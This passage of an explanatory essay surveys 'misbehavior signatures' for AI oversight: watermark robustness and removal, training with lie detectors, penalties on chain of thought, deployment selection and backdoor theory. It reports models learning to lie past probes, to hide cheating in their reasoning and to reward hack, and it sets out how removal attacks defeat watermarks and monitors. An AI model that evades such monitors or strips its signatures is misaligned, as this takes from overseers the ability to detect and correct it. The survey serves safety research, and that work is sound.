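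The watermark also seemed hard to remove without harming the model's accuracy. When Jia and colleagues deleted rarely used neurons from a copy, the watermark's success rate fell below 20% only after the copy's accuracy had dropped by more than 40 points. They acknowledge that anyone who knows the secret mark and the training settings can defeat the watermark, so it depends on secrecy, as a canary behavior does.

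### The defeat of entangled watermarks

The large loss in performance that Jia and colleagues saw when removing entangled watermarks was due to the removal methods they tried. In *MarkErase*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that a small set of clean examples was enough to reduce the watermarks' success to nearly zero, with minimal loss on the main task.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found the same with another method in *Class-feature Watermark*, published in conference proceedings in 2026. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, they cut the success rate of an entangled watermark from 99.88% to 8.75%, below the 17.5% that a classifier without the watermark scored by chance. Accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. In their results, one of eight earlier removal methods had already reduced this watermark's success rate to 12.65%, lowering accuracy by 1.8 points, although they say that all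 eight fail against entangled watermarks.

So the classifier's ability and its watermark used many of the same neurons, but the ability didn't depend on the watermark. If a developer protects another signature in the same way, its security depends on how hard it is to remove by the easiest method. Trying several methods gives only an upper limit on that difficulty, because somebody may later find an easier one.

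### Class-feature watermarks

Xiao and colleagues think the weakness arises because the owner slightly alters an ordinary picture and gives it a new label, so the network has to separate two nearly identical inputs. Their class-feature watermark avoids this by adding a new category. In one CIFAR-10 test, this category consisted of 250 pictures of unrelated things, all with the same made-up label. A classifier without the watermark would give these pictures many different labels.

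After teaching the classifier the made-up category, they fine-tune it with

L = L_keep − λ₁·L_similar + λ₂·L_spread

L_keep preserves accuracy on both the real categories and the made-up one. L_similar is the cosine similarity between the average activations of the made-up category and those of ordinary pictures, summed over several layers. Training increases it, which entangles the made-up category with the ordinary pictures. L_spread estimates how far apart the made-up category's members would drift if someone copied the model, and training reduces it.

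They then applied their own removal method to classifiers for images, text and speech. In the original models, the watermark's score stayed at about 95% or more. In copies, it ranged from 65% to 89%, compared with 7% to 15% in models that never had the watermark. (The paper's abstract gives 70.15% as the minimum for copies, but one of the detailed results is 64.67%.) Accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points on four of the five datasets and by almost three points on the fifth.

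The score is more lenient than the one for entangled watermarks because it counts pictures that get either the made-up label or the one other label they tend to get after removal. In a test of a simpler version, the share with the made-up label fell from 100% to 19.6%, so most of the behavior the owner had planted was gone. The pictures' activations still formed a cluster, which an owner can use as evidence.

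The same team also designed the watermark and the removal method, and built the watermark specifically to resist that method. Entangled watermarks had also passed their designers' tests. Someone who tries to remove a class-feature watermark may do better than the team's method did. Nobody has shown that class-feature watermarks work for a large language model.

### Watermarks in open weights

The program that favors certain words runs outside the language model, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out. A developer who wants to watermark an open model must put the pattern into the weights, where later fine-tuning can change it.

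In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested how well such watermarks last. One method trains the model to imitate its own output with the favored words added. Another, GaussMark, adds a small amount of random noise to chosen weights. They applied both to Llama-2 7B, changed the model in ways that ordinary users do, and measured how many of 100 texts they could still detect at a false alarm rate of 5%:

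| Change to the model | Trained on favored words | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Storing each weight in 4 bits | 99% | 96% |
| Setting half of the weights to zero | 100% | 94% |
| LoRA fine-tuning on math | 99% | 96% |
| Full fine-tuning on math | 55% | 66% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text | 22% | 29% |

Simplifying the weights leaves the model's behavior nearly unchanged, so it makes sense that the watermark survives. Full fine-tuning on broad web text, however, teaches the model to write without the watermark in many contexts. Each fine-tuning run lasted 2,500 steps, and none targeted the watermark. The researchers concluded that no existing method was durable enough.

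Watermarks survive fine-tuning better when the model has trained on more watermarked text. In a test with a small GPT-2 model, training on 9 billion watermarked tokens instead of 40 million raised detection after fine-tuning on web text from 73% to 84%. When the model was trained only on watermarked text from the start, detection after fine-tuning on math was 96%, compared with 66% for the short training. Maini and colleagues similarly found that harmfulness tags lasted better when the model had learned them in pretraining.

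*MarkTune* (2025) improves on these results by fine-tuning a model on its own output, rewarding a strong GaussMark signal and penalizing lower quality. It reports that detection is close to that of an external watermarking program and that the watermark is robust to text editing and to attacks on the weights.

OpenStamp changes the model's last layer, which multiplies the activations h by a matrix U to get a score for every word. Bakshi and colleagues replace U with U + ΔW, where

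ΔW = GSP

P converts the activations into numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings. S uses those numbers to choose from a fixed set of lists of favored words, and G raises the scores of the words on the chosen list. Because the choice of list depends on meaning, rephrasing a text removes less of the watermark. On Llama-2 7B, at a false alarm rate of 1%, the method detected the watermark in at least 99.9% of the original texts and 90.7% of paraphrased ones.

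Their detector doesn't count words. It compares how likely the text is under the watermarked model and under the original:

score = (1/T) Σ log(p_watermarked / p_original)

This catches more watermarked text, but the typical score of ordinary text depends on who wrote it, so the developer can't calculate a false alarm rate from a formula. The developer also has to keep the original last layer secret, which rules the method out for models whose original weights are already public.

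A model can't write without its last layer, which makes that layer a promising place for a lasting signature, although fine-tuning can adjust the layer without replacing it. When Bakshi and colleagues reset the layer to random weights and trained it on 800 million tokens, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 352, compared with 15 for the intact watermarked model. Every watermark they tested weakened during LoRA training on web text. After the model was trained on instructions and answers, they could still detect OpenStamp in all news-style texts but in only 69.9% of the model's answers to instructions.

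Gloaguen and colleagues saw the same pattern in their math test, where the watermark weakened most on math. If signatures behave the same way, they would fade fastest in the kind of work a customer trains the model to do, which is also where the customer will use it most.

### Watermarks for one subject

A model can also learn to watermark only some of its answers. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) trained models to do so only in French. An owner who suspects that a website is running a stolen model can ask it questions in French and look for the watermark. The training minimizes

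L = L_mark + λ·L_rest

L_mark applies to French text. At each token, it takes the original model's word probabilities, raises those of the favored words, and measures the KL divergence between the result and the new model's probabilities. L_rest applies to other text and adds up every increase in a word's probability compared with the original model. Probabilities sum to 1, so any change raises at least one of them, and L_rest is zero only if nothing has changed.

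To detect the watermark, the researchers joined 1,000 replies of up to 200 tokens and tested them as one long text. They found it every time on three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, even after fine-tuning the models on French conversations or rewriting the replies with a program designed to remove watermarks.

Joining the replies explains much of this success. The researchers favored a quarter of the vocabulary, so suppose that fine-tuning has almost erased the watermark and 27% of tokens are favored instead of the expected 25%. For one reply of 200 tokens, z is

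(54 − 50) / √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.65

which nobody could tell from chance. For 1,000 such replies, z is about 20.7.

The watermark also stayed within its subject. Marking a model's answers about math left no sign of the watermark in 1,000 answers about medicine, programming or general topics. A watermark on French alone lasted longer under fine-tuning on other subjects than a watermark on everything. But it lowered the quality of the French answers. Another model's average rating of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers in French fell from 6.9 to 4.8 out of 10, while its ratings for math and general questions barely changed.

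The condition for watermarking can be a special token instead of a subject. Gloaguen and colleagues trained a small model to watermark its text whenever such a token came first. They detected the watermark in more than 95% of texts written with the token, at a false alarm rate of 1%, and the model wrote almost no watermarked text without it.

### A watermark only for harmful text

Gloaguen and colleagues propose harmful text as another domain to watermark, which would make the watermark a signature of misbehavior. The requirements for such a watermark have to be inferred from their other results.

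The first requirement is training data that includes both harmful and acceptable answers on the same topics. L_mark would apply to the harmful answers and L_rest to all acceptable ones. Without acceptable answers about chemistry, for example, the model might learn to mark everything it writes on the subject, and answers to a teacher's questions would be falsely flagged.

French is also much easier to recognize than harm. Almost any French sentence can be identified as French from its text, but a false report of a test result can be identical to a true one. For the watermark to appear on the false report and not the true one, the model's activations must differ between the two, and training must have tied the watermark to that difference.

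Detection would also be harder, because an overseer trying to catch a single harmful answer can't join 1,000 answers together. With a quarter of the vocabulary favored, reaching a z-score of 4.2 requires 76 favored tokens out of 200, or 38%. If the harmful part is only 20 tokens long, 14 must be favored, or 70%, and a one-word lie could carry no watermark.

However, the false alarm rate could be very low. In the earlier example of a million answers, 100 of them harmful, a threshold of 4.2 would produce about 11 false flags by chance, compared with 9,999 at a false alarm rate of 1%. If the watermark appeared only on harmful answers and the test caught 95 of them, about nine flags in ten would be correct. But the formula covers only false flags that occur by chance. If the model also put the watermark on 1% of its acceptable answers, the test would correctly detect those watermarks, and the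 overseer would again have about 10,000 false flags.

Unlike a red flag token, a watermark is spread over the whole text, so a user can't delete it by removing one token. Anyone with the key can also test text they find online without access to the model. A watermark might therefore help trace harmful text from an open model, which a red flag token doesn't do, but only if the user doesn't rewrite the text first.

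### The impossibility theorem

How far can a watermark resist rewriting? Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without making the output significantly worse. A weak watermark has to survive only a specified set of changes, such as replacing a few words. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

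- The attacker can judge quality, meaning whether one answer to a prompt is at least as good as another.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes can lead from any good answer to any other.

In the proof, every good answer to a prompt is a point, and a line connects two points if one small change turns the first into the second. The attacker starts at the watermarked answer and takes a random walk along these lines, undoing any change that makes the answer worse. After enough steps, the attacker's position hardly depends on the starting point or on the secret key, because the key had no influence on the steps.

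The attacker therefore ends up with a good answer that is unrelated to the key. A useful detector must rarely flag such answers, since a person might have written them. If the detector's false alarm rate is ε and the walk is long enough, the final answer escapes detection with probability close to 1 − ε, so a lower false alarm rate makes the attack more likely to succeed.

The basic theorem gives about half that probability because it assumes that the lines connect all good answers only when the starting point is of at least typical quality. With a false alarm rate of 10%, the attack succeeds about 45% of the time. A stronger version of the assumption raises this to nearly 90%. The number of changes the attacker has to try grows with the length of the walk and with the share of changes that reduce quality.

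If a prompt has only one good answer, the attacker can't switch to another. But such a prompt can't have a watermark either, because a watermark needs several good answers to choose from. Zhang and colleagues also tested the argument on three text watermarks. For the watermark that favors certain words, the average z fell from 6.2 to 1.6, while GPT-4 rated the final texts as only slightly worse. The researchers expect the assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve, because better models are better judges of quality.

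The theorem means that a determined user can probably remove a watermark from harmful text before publishing it. But the walk begins only once the user has the answer, so a provider who tests each answer before sending it could still detect the watermark.

The theorem also doesn't directly cover a canary behavior or a loss of ability, which are properties of the model. To use the same approach against them, an attacker would have to make a series of small changes to the model's weights, checking after each one that the model was still as useful. Zhang and colleagues don't prove that these changes would lead to a model without the signature, and each check would take far more work than judging one text.

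A signature that the misbehavior can't occur without differs from a watermark in a more basic way. The proof requires that good answers exist without the watermark, and they do, because people write them and the detector must not flag those. A misbehavior detector only has to avoid flagging acceptable behavior. If every effective way to steal a file created a record of the transfer, the detector could flag all of them without false alarms, and the thief's walk would have no unflagged theft to reach. Owls and favored words aren't signatures of this kind, since a model can do the same harm without them.

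## Whether optimization strips the signature away

Even if a model could misbehave without its signature, training won't necessarily push it to do so. That depends on how much a flag reduces the model's reward and how much ability the model would lose along with the signature.

### When removal pays

The numbers in this example are an illustration and don't come from an experiment. Suppose misbehavior earns a model 10 points of reward on a task, and good behavior earns 0. The signature accompanies the misbehavior 90% of the time, and each flag costs the model 5 points. On average, misbehavior is then worth

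10 − 0.9 × 5 = 5.5

Now suppose training could break the coupling, but the model would then lose ability worth K points. Misbehavior without the signature would be worth 10 − K. If K is 0, it is worth 10 points, so training favors removing the signature. If K is 6, it is worth 4 points, and the signature stays.

A developer who sees all these flags might raise the penalty to 12 points. Misbehavior with the signature is then worth 10 − 0.9 × 12 = −0.8, less than good behavior. But at K = 6, misbehavior without the signature is still worth 10 − 6 = 4, more than either alternative. Good behavior is the best option only when K is above 10.

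| Cost of a flag | K | Misbehavior with the signature | Misbehavior without it | What training favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5.5 | 10 | Misbehavior without the signature |
| 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 4 | Misbehavior with the signature |
| 12 | 6 | −0.8 | 4 | Misbehavior without the signature |
| 12 | 11 | −0.8 | −1 | Good behavior |

A harsher penalty can therefore break a coupling that a milder one leaves intact. At K = 6, the model's misbehavior is usually flagged until the penalty passes about 6.7 points, after which the flags disappear and the misbehavior continues.

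Let g be the gain from misbehavior, d the detection rate, c the penalty for a flag, and K the reward a model loses by removing its signature. A misbehaving model keeps its signature if K is greater than dc. Good behavior scores higher than misbehavior if K and dc are both greater than g. Raising the penalty increases only dc, while reducing g makes both K > g and dc > g easier to meet. If the developer fixes a flaw in the scoring so that misbehavior earns 3 points instead of 10, good behavior scores higher at K = 6 even with the milder penalty.

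False alarms also create some pressure to lose the signature, even in a model that never misbehaves. If 1% of acceptable answers carry the signature and each flag deducts 5 points, the model loses an average of 0.05 points per answer. When K is close to zero, training would slightly favor removing the signature, and the developer might mistake the drop in false alarms for an improvement.

This condition determines which way training pushes the model, but not how quickly the model changes. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior the model tries, so misbehavior without the signature has to occur before training can favor it. If the detection rate is 90%, one misbehaving answer in ten already lacks the signature, so training can favor such answers from the start.

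### Penalties for bad reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning sometimes includes a plan to cheat. In 2025, OpenAI tested the effect of penalizing such plans during training. As *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* summarizes the result, this training can produce reasoning that contains bad behavior the monitor can't detect. In terms of the example, K was small because the cheating didn't depend on stating the plan openly.

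OpenAI suggested penalizing only the final output, not the reasoning. The same paper reports that this can still make the reasoning less open, for two reasons. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may generalize to safe-looking reasoning. Second, the answer depends on the text before it, so safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking answer more likely, and training that rewards the answer then strengthens the reasoning that led to it.

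*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* tests a remedy for each cause and reports that the remedies made the reasoning easier to monitor in two of three settings, with task performance as good as before or better. A developer can therefore reduce this pressure without giving up performance, but hiding the reasoning from the grader isn't enough to eliminate it.

The same thing could happen to a designed signature. A developer might promise never to penalize a confession or a flag token, but still penalize bad answers. If the habit of looking safe can spread from answers to reasoning, it might also spread to the confession or flag.

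Some pressures on written reasoning have nothing to do with safety. *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties, which encourage models to compress their reasoning, and notes that larger models may rely less on written reasoning and that new designs might not write any. To track such changes, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests of how easy reasoning is to monitor and studied the effect of further reinforcement learning.

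### Training with lie detectors

A model's activations aren't part of its written output, so a signature there might be harder to train away. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested this with a linear probe that detects lies. Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened.

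They trained the probe on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. The setup imitates a company with two kinds of reviewer. Cheap reviewers prefer a lie if they don't notice it, while expensive reviewers prefer the truth but see only the answers that the probe flags. Cundy and Gleave simulated both with fixed rewards:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Lie that the probe misses | +2 |
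| Truth | +1 |
| Lie that the probe flags | −1 |

They turned these rewards into preferences between pairs of answers and trained the model on those preferences. The probe had no other role in the training.

This is a real case of the cost condition. A lie earns 1 point more than the truth, and a flag subtracts 3. If the probe caught a random share d of lies, lying would be worth 1 − 3d, so telling the truth would score higher whenever d was above one third. But lies that the probe misses are worth 1 − K, so honesty is safe only if K is greater than 1.

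The results show why the random calculation is misleading. With a probe that caught 57% of lies in the dataset, lying at random would have lost 0.71 points on average, yet the trained model lied in 93% of its answers:

| Training method | Lies in the dataset that the probe caught | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

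In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training strengthens the ones that score best. DPO learns from fixed pairs of answers instead of the model's own attempts, so the model gets no direct feedback on which of its own lies would get past the probe. Lying increased sharply with GRPO once the probe's detection rate fell below about 75%, but with DPO it rose gradually and stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates.

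The strength of the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the version before reinforcement learning, also made a large difference. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, lying fell toward zero as Cundy and Gleave strengthened the penalty. When the penalty was weak, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. It works like K in the example, penalizing the model for changing its behavior enough to lose the signature.

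Training hadn't completely erased the signature either. Most lies from the 93% model scored below the probe's threshold, but many still scored much higher than truthful answers. An overseer could have caught these by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms. It would therefore make sense to keep a stricter test in reserve until training has ended.

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on models of up to 405 billion parameters. They set the probe to catch 99% of the lies in the dataset and adjusted the KL penalty so that every model moved about the same distance from its starting point. Undetected lies made up 34% of answers from the smallest Llama model (1 billion parameters) and 14% of answers from the largest.

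The probe's 99% detection rate is for lies that were in the dataset before training, while the 14% rate of undetected lies is for the trained model's own answers. The researchers also used a less sensitive threshold for the final test than for training. In the earlier study, a threshold of that kind caught about 80% of lies, so the more sensitive training threshold might catch some of the 14%.

Better detection explains only part of the improvement with size. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the final rate of undetected lies depended about equally on how strongly the reward model preferred undetected lies and how often the model told them before reinforcement learning began. Larger models started out more honest, and the KL penalty kept them close to that starting point. A signature may therefore last longer in a model with little inclination to misbehave, where the overseer needs it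 least.

Retraining the probe on the trained model's activations left the rates of undetected lies essentially unchanged, so the activations' drift away from the outdated probe wasn't the main reason the lies escaped detection.

False alarms were a bigger problem. When the researchers trained the probe on text by other models but fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama on its own text, the more sensitive settings flagged over half of truthful answers. Qwen models with a probe trained on a different dataset had false alarm rates above 30% at a detection rate of 90%. In ordinary use of the method, false alarms waste the time of expensive reviewers. A cheaper version rejects every flagged answer without review, so it penalizes flagged truths as much as flagged lies. Even so, its rate of undetected lies was only about 10% to 20% at high detection rates.

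Hollinsworth and colleagues also cite work that puts a probe-based penalty directly into reinforcement learning. Models could learn to evade the probe, but a strong enough KL penalty or a heavy enough probe penalty prevented this. The success of the heavy probe penalty is consistent with the warning about harsh penalties, because a harsh penalty can lead to either hidden misbehavior or good behavior. In the example, a penalty of 12 for being flagged leads to hidden misbehavior at K = 6 and to good behavior at K = 11. A developer who doesn't know K can't tell in advance which of these a harsher penalty will bring.

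Both lie detector studies used patterns the models already had, so they don't measure how long a signature would last if a developer built it into the activations. Their simulated reviewers also always compared one lie with one truth, which real reviewers rarely do.

### Accidental training on reasoning

Developers can also apply optimization pressure to a signature by mistake. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the reward code access to the written reasoning of its model Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

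Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the model's reasoning. It thinks it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets, and its tests showed a modest increase in secret-keeping compared with earlier models. The tests don't show whether the error caused the increase.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts this as at least the second independent accident of its kind. An earlier one affected less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, near the end of its training. Redwood Research argues that somebody who read 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have noticed the larger error. If 8% of inputs contain the reasoning, the chance that 100 random ones all lack it is

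0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0002

The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. An automatic test could cover many more episodes by changing only the reasoning in each one, scoring it again and checking whether the score changes. Redwood Research estimates that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

These accidents may not be the main source of pressure on the reasoning. Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's models don't sharply separate their reasoning from their output and sometimes reason in the output, which is scored in training. If so, pressure on outputs would be spreading to reasoning in practice. Redwood also notes that Anthropic's case for the model's safety doesn't rely heavily on written reasoning, so protecting that reasoning wasn't a top priority.

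A flag token or a canary behavior would need the same protection. Many teams may write reward code for one model, and each could accidentally score the signature. The automatic test would also work for a flag token, since a developer can insert or delete the token and check whether the score changes. Pressure on a canary would be harder to find, because a human or AI grader may dislike answers that mention owls.

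### Fading under later fine-tuning

When a customer fine-tunes a model on unrelated data, the training neither penalizes the signature nor maintains it, so the signature may fade. Measurements of how much fades vary widely. Training on fewer than 150 good examples nearly removed the visible misalignment that insecure code had caused, though coding cues can bring such misalignment back. Watermarks in a model's weights survived 2,500 steps of LoRA training on math almost intact, but 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text removed most of them.

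These figures compare a model only before and after training, so they don't show how quickly the signature faded. To measure that, a developer has to test several checkpoints. The differences suggest that a signature lasts longer if the developer installs it with more training and the customer changes less of the network. Ordinary data can also keep a signature from appearing at all, as happened when mixed data prevented SEAM models from collapsing.

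Partial fading of the signature matters less if the overseer can repeat the test. Suppose the owl canary appears in 64.2% of a misaligned model's answers, and later training reduces this to 20%. An overseer who asks five questions and flags any model that mentions an owl would have missed 0.6% of misaligned models before that training, but would miss about 33% after it. Asking more questions can make up for this. If clean models still mention owls in 1.3% of answers, an overseer who asks 60 questions and flags models with five or more owl answers would miss about 0.4% of misaligned models and flag about 0.1% of clean ones.

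An overseer can easily ask a model sixty questions about animals to detect a weakened signature that marks the whole model. But if a flag token's detection rate falls from 64.2% to 20%, the overseer can't make up the difference by asking more questions, because each harmful answer occurs once and either carries the token or doesn't. A signature that marks single acts therefore needs either more durable training than one that marks the whole model or a provider who reinstalls it after each fine-tuning.

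### People who hold the weights

In general, signatures that survive ordinary fine-tuning have often failed when somebody with the weights set out to remove them, as entangled watermarks did.

The cost condition suggests why this case is difficult. Most of the work of removing a signature is done once, however many times the person later uses the model. Suppose removal takes work worth 6,000 points and the model then performs 10,000 harmful tasks. The work comes to 0.6 points per task, while each task earns 10. If the person publishes the altered weights, other people can use them with almost no work of their own.

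A loss of ability is different because it recurs with every task. It can discourage misuse no matter how many people share the weights, as long as they can't restore the ability or get an equally good model elsewhere. For an open model, the permanent loss in performance is therefore a better measure of K than the number of training steps needed to remove the signature.

### The model itself

Research has shown that models can learn to evade monitors under some conditions. OpenAI finds that models' reasoning is generally easy to monitor today but warns that this may not last. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue to misbehavior.

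Here K is the ability a model loses by leaving the signature out. Anthropic makes this kind of argument about written reasoning. A model solves difficult problems step by step in its text, and each step can build on earlier ones. If it never writes about a topic, its thinking about that topic has to fit into the much more limited computation behind a single token. Anthropic therefore expects Claude Mythos Preview to be considerably worse at doing a complicated task secretly than openly.

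The argument doesn't cover misbehavior that takes little thought. Anthropic gives subtle sandbagging as a possible example. Redwood Research makes a related distinction between a model's tendency to write out its reasoning and its need to do so. Redwood thinks training against the reasoning mostly weakens the tendency. If so, such training would remove the signature from simple misbehavior first, and an overseer would still see the plans for complicated misbehavior.

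### A flag without consequences

If penalizing signatures drives them away, a developer could leave them unpenalized. One proposal from an online discussion gives the model an extra output during training, a flag meaning roughly that the model is going along with a training example under protest and that somebody should review it. Training never rewards or punishes the flag, and people read the flags and investigate.

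In the earlier example, this sets the penalty for a flag to zero. Misbehavior then earns 10 points with the signature and 10 − K without it, so removing the signature never raises the reward unless the model works better without it. Consistent with this, the admissions that Turpin and colleagues trained into their model became more common during reinforcement learning that neither rewarded nor penalized them. OpenAI's confessions improved even under a weak judge when admitting a violation didn't reduce the reward for the answer.

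But training that never rewards a flag also does nothing directly to maintain it. The flag may grow stronger if it helps the model reach a rewarded answer, as the admissions apparently did, or it may fade from disuse. The developer could refresh it between training stages with examples in which the flag is correct, although that amounts to rewarding it slightly.

The main objection is that developers' responses to the flags will select against models that produce them, even though no training step penalizes the flags. A developer who finds that a model cheated throughout its training won't release it. They will change something and train another model, and repeat this until the flags are rare.

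Defenders reply that some pressure on the signature is unavoidable, because flags are useless if nobody acts on them. The person who raised the objection agreed, so the remaining disagreement is about how the developer should use the flags, since some uses put much less pressure on the signature than others.

If the flags reveal that a test accepts fake solutions, the developer can fix the test. This reduces what the model gains from cheating without penalizing it for flagging. Anthropic describes this as the right response to most reward hacks it detects. Fixing tests can't help with cheating that the model doesn't flag, so over time the remaining flaws will tend to be those that no signature reveals.

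### Selection at deployment

Choosing among finished models puts less pressure on a signature than training against it does, and a calculation shows how much less it can be. Suppose that 10% of a developer's training runs produce an aligned model, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and fails the 90% of misaligned models that show the signature.

If the developer trains directly against the test, misaligned models may learn to pass it without becoming aligned. In the worst case, every model passes and still only 10% are aligned. If the developer instead saves the test for the end, discards each model that fails and trains another with a different idea, the odds that a passing model is aligned are

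(0.1 × 0.9) : (0.9 × 0.1) = 1 : 1

This gives a probability of 50%. Because the developer didn't change any model to fit the test, the test keeps its original error rates. But every misaligned model that passes lacks the signature, so the signature can't detect any misaligned model that is released. After release, the overseer needs another signature that fails for different reasons.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that holding the test back isn't always better. It writes the odds for a passing model as

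odds(aligned | pass) = P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned) × odds(aligned)

and points out that the training method affects every term. Suppose that training on the test makes it useless, so that every model passes, but also raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%. The result is then better than the 50% from holding the test back. This might happen if training applies the pressure early, before a model is capable enough to fake the test.

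Retraining until a model passes is also expensive. Only 18% of models pass in the post's example, so the developer needs 5.6 runs on average. At a hypothetical $10 billion per run, this comes to about $56 billion. The post recommends using failed runs to learn which training ideas to avoid, rather than simply trying again.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. The post doubts this, because the same people, data and methods shape all of them. In an extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all of a developer's ideas work and a 90% chance that none do:

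| Test results | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
|---|---|
| Pass at the first attempt | 50% |
| One failure, then a pass | 10% |
| Two failures, then a pass | 1.2% |

Here the developer eventually gets a passing model whether or not any of the ideas work. If the developer keeps trying without counting the failures, the test adds nothing to the original 10%. An outsider judging the released model should therefore ask how many earlier versions showed the signature.

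Anthropic tries to limit this pressure by keeping three sets of data apart. Its monitoring and audits are a final test that it doesn't train or tune against. When they reveal a problem, staff build a simple evaluation that recreates it and use that to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix comes from a third source. Information from the monitors still reaches the training indirectly. Anthropic says it looks for the root cause of a subtle problem before it applies a fix.

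Whether this is enough depends partly on how many times a developer repeats the loop. In Anthropic's test of its training monitor, every known reward hack still counted as a severe issue after one attempt to disguise it, but about 40% no longer did after repeated attempts with feedback. Anthropic considers repeated disguise an unrealistically adversarial test for a monitor it doesn't train against, but the result still suggests that a signature can survive a few rounds of selection and fail after many. Selection can also build up across model generations if new models learn from older models' transcripts, which Anthropic uses early in training.

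### Optimizing prompts instead of weights

The choice of optimizer also affects whether a signature survives. The automatic search in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* changes only the task model's instructions, while reinforcement learning changes its weights. In the search, a strong language model reads the current instructions and some of the task model's answers with their scores, then writes new instructions. The search keeps the versions that score better and repeats.

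The researchers used three tasks with flawed rewards. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint to a wrong answer, and the model earned reward for following it. Another rewarded the model for agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI. In the third, the model was asked to write a chain of linked words and criticize each link honestly, but it could influence the grader by leaving the criticism out.

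The cost condition helps explain why the optimized instructions revealed cheating more consistently than the reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning did. The search can improve the score only by writing instructions that the task model can follow, so the words that reveal the cheating usually also cause it.

The researchers tested this by having another model delete the instructions that described cheating. Cheating and the flawed reward both fell, while a score for what the designers actually wanted rose. Removing the signature thus removed much of the misbehavior, as designers of couplings hope.

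In two of the three tasks, no prompt fully matched reinforcement learning, so a developer who needs the best performance will still want to change the weights. All the tasks allowed cheating that needs no written reasoning, which puts reasoning monitors at a disadvantage. In most experiments the researchers also told the search to look for exploits, though they report that the instructions remained easier to monitor even without this request.

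The instructions don't always mention cheating openly, either. A few prompts caused it indirectly, and other search methods can find effective prompts that people can't read. Penalizing instructions that mention cheating would tend to push the search toward such prompts. The instructions also don't need to mention cheating that the model does without being told.

A developer can combine the two methods by giving the search example answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning and using it to look for a written description of that model's habits. The description could reveal a strategy that no longer appears in the trained model's reasoning, and the developer could use it to repair the task before training the next model.

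### What backdoor theory implies

Installing a hidden signature in a model is similar to planting a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's behavior when a secret trigger appears. If nobody could find a backdoor, perhaps nobody could find a signature and deliberately remove it.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that any model can be given a backdoor that people can't detect by testing its responses, and that for certain training methods that use random features, the backdoor stays undetectable even to somebody who has the weights and the training data.

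These proofs don't transfer easily to misbehavior signatures. An attacker can keep a backdoor's trigger secret, so other people have practically no chance of setting it off. The trigger for a misbehavior signature is the misbehavior itself, so anyone who makes the model misbehave will set it off and may notice that the model has started to talk about owls. A developer could hide the response instead, for example with a watermark that only a key holder can read, but the secret would then be in the output, where rewriting can remove it.

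An undetectable backdoor isn't necessarily permanent either. A 2025 paper by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues is about removing backdoors without detecting them. If a general treatment can remove a backdoor that nobody has found, secrecy alone won't protect a signature. The proofs of undetectability also don't give a defender a value for K, because they don't establish how much ability a model would lose along with the backdoor.

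Another difficulty is that developers install signatures by training the model on chosen examples, much as an attacker plants a backdoor by poisoning the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that such backdoors lack cryptographic protection. Until somebody proves otherwise for a particular method, a developer should assume that a capable person with the weights could find an owl canary or a flag token.

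If outsiders can't detect a planted signature, customers would also have to trust the developer that the hidden rule only reports misbehavior and that nothing else was planted. The developer could describe the rule to an independent auditor, but the auditor could confirm only that this rule exists, and couldn't rule out others.
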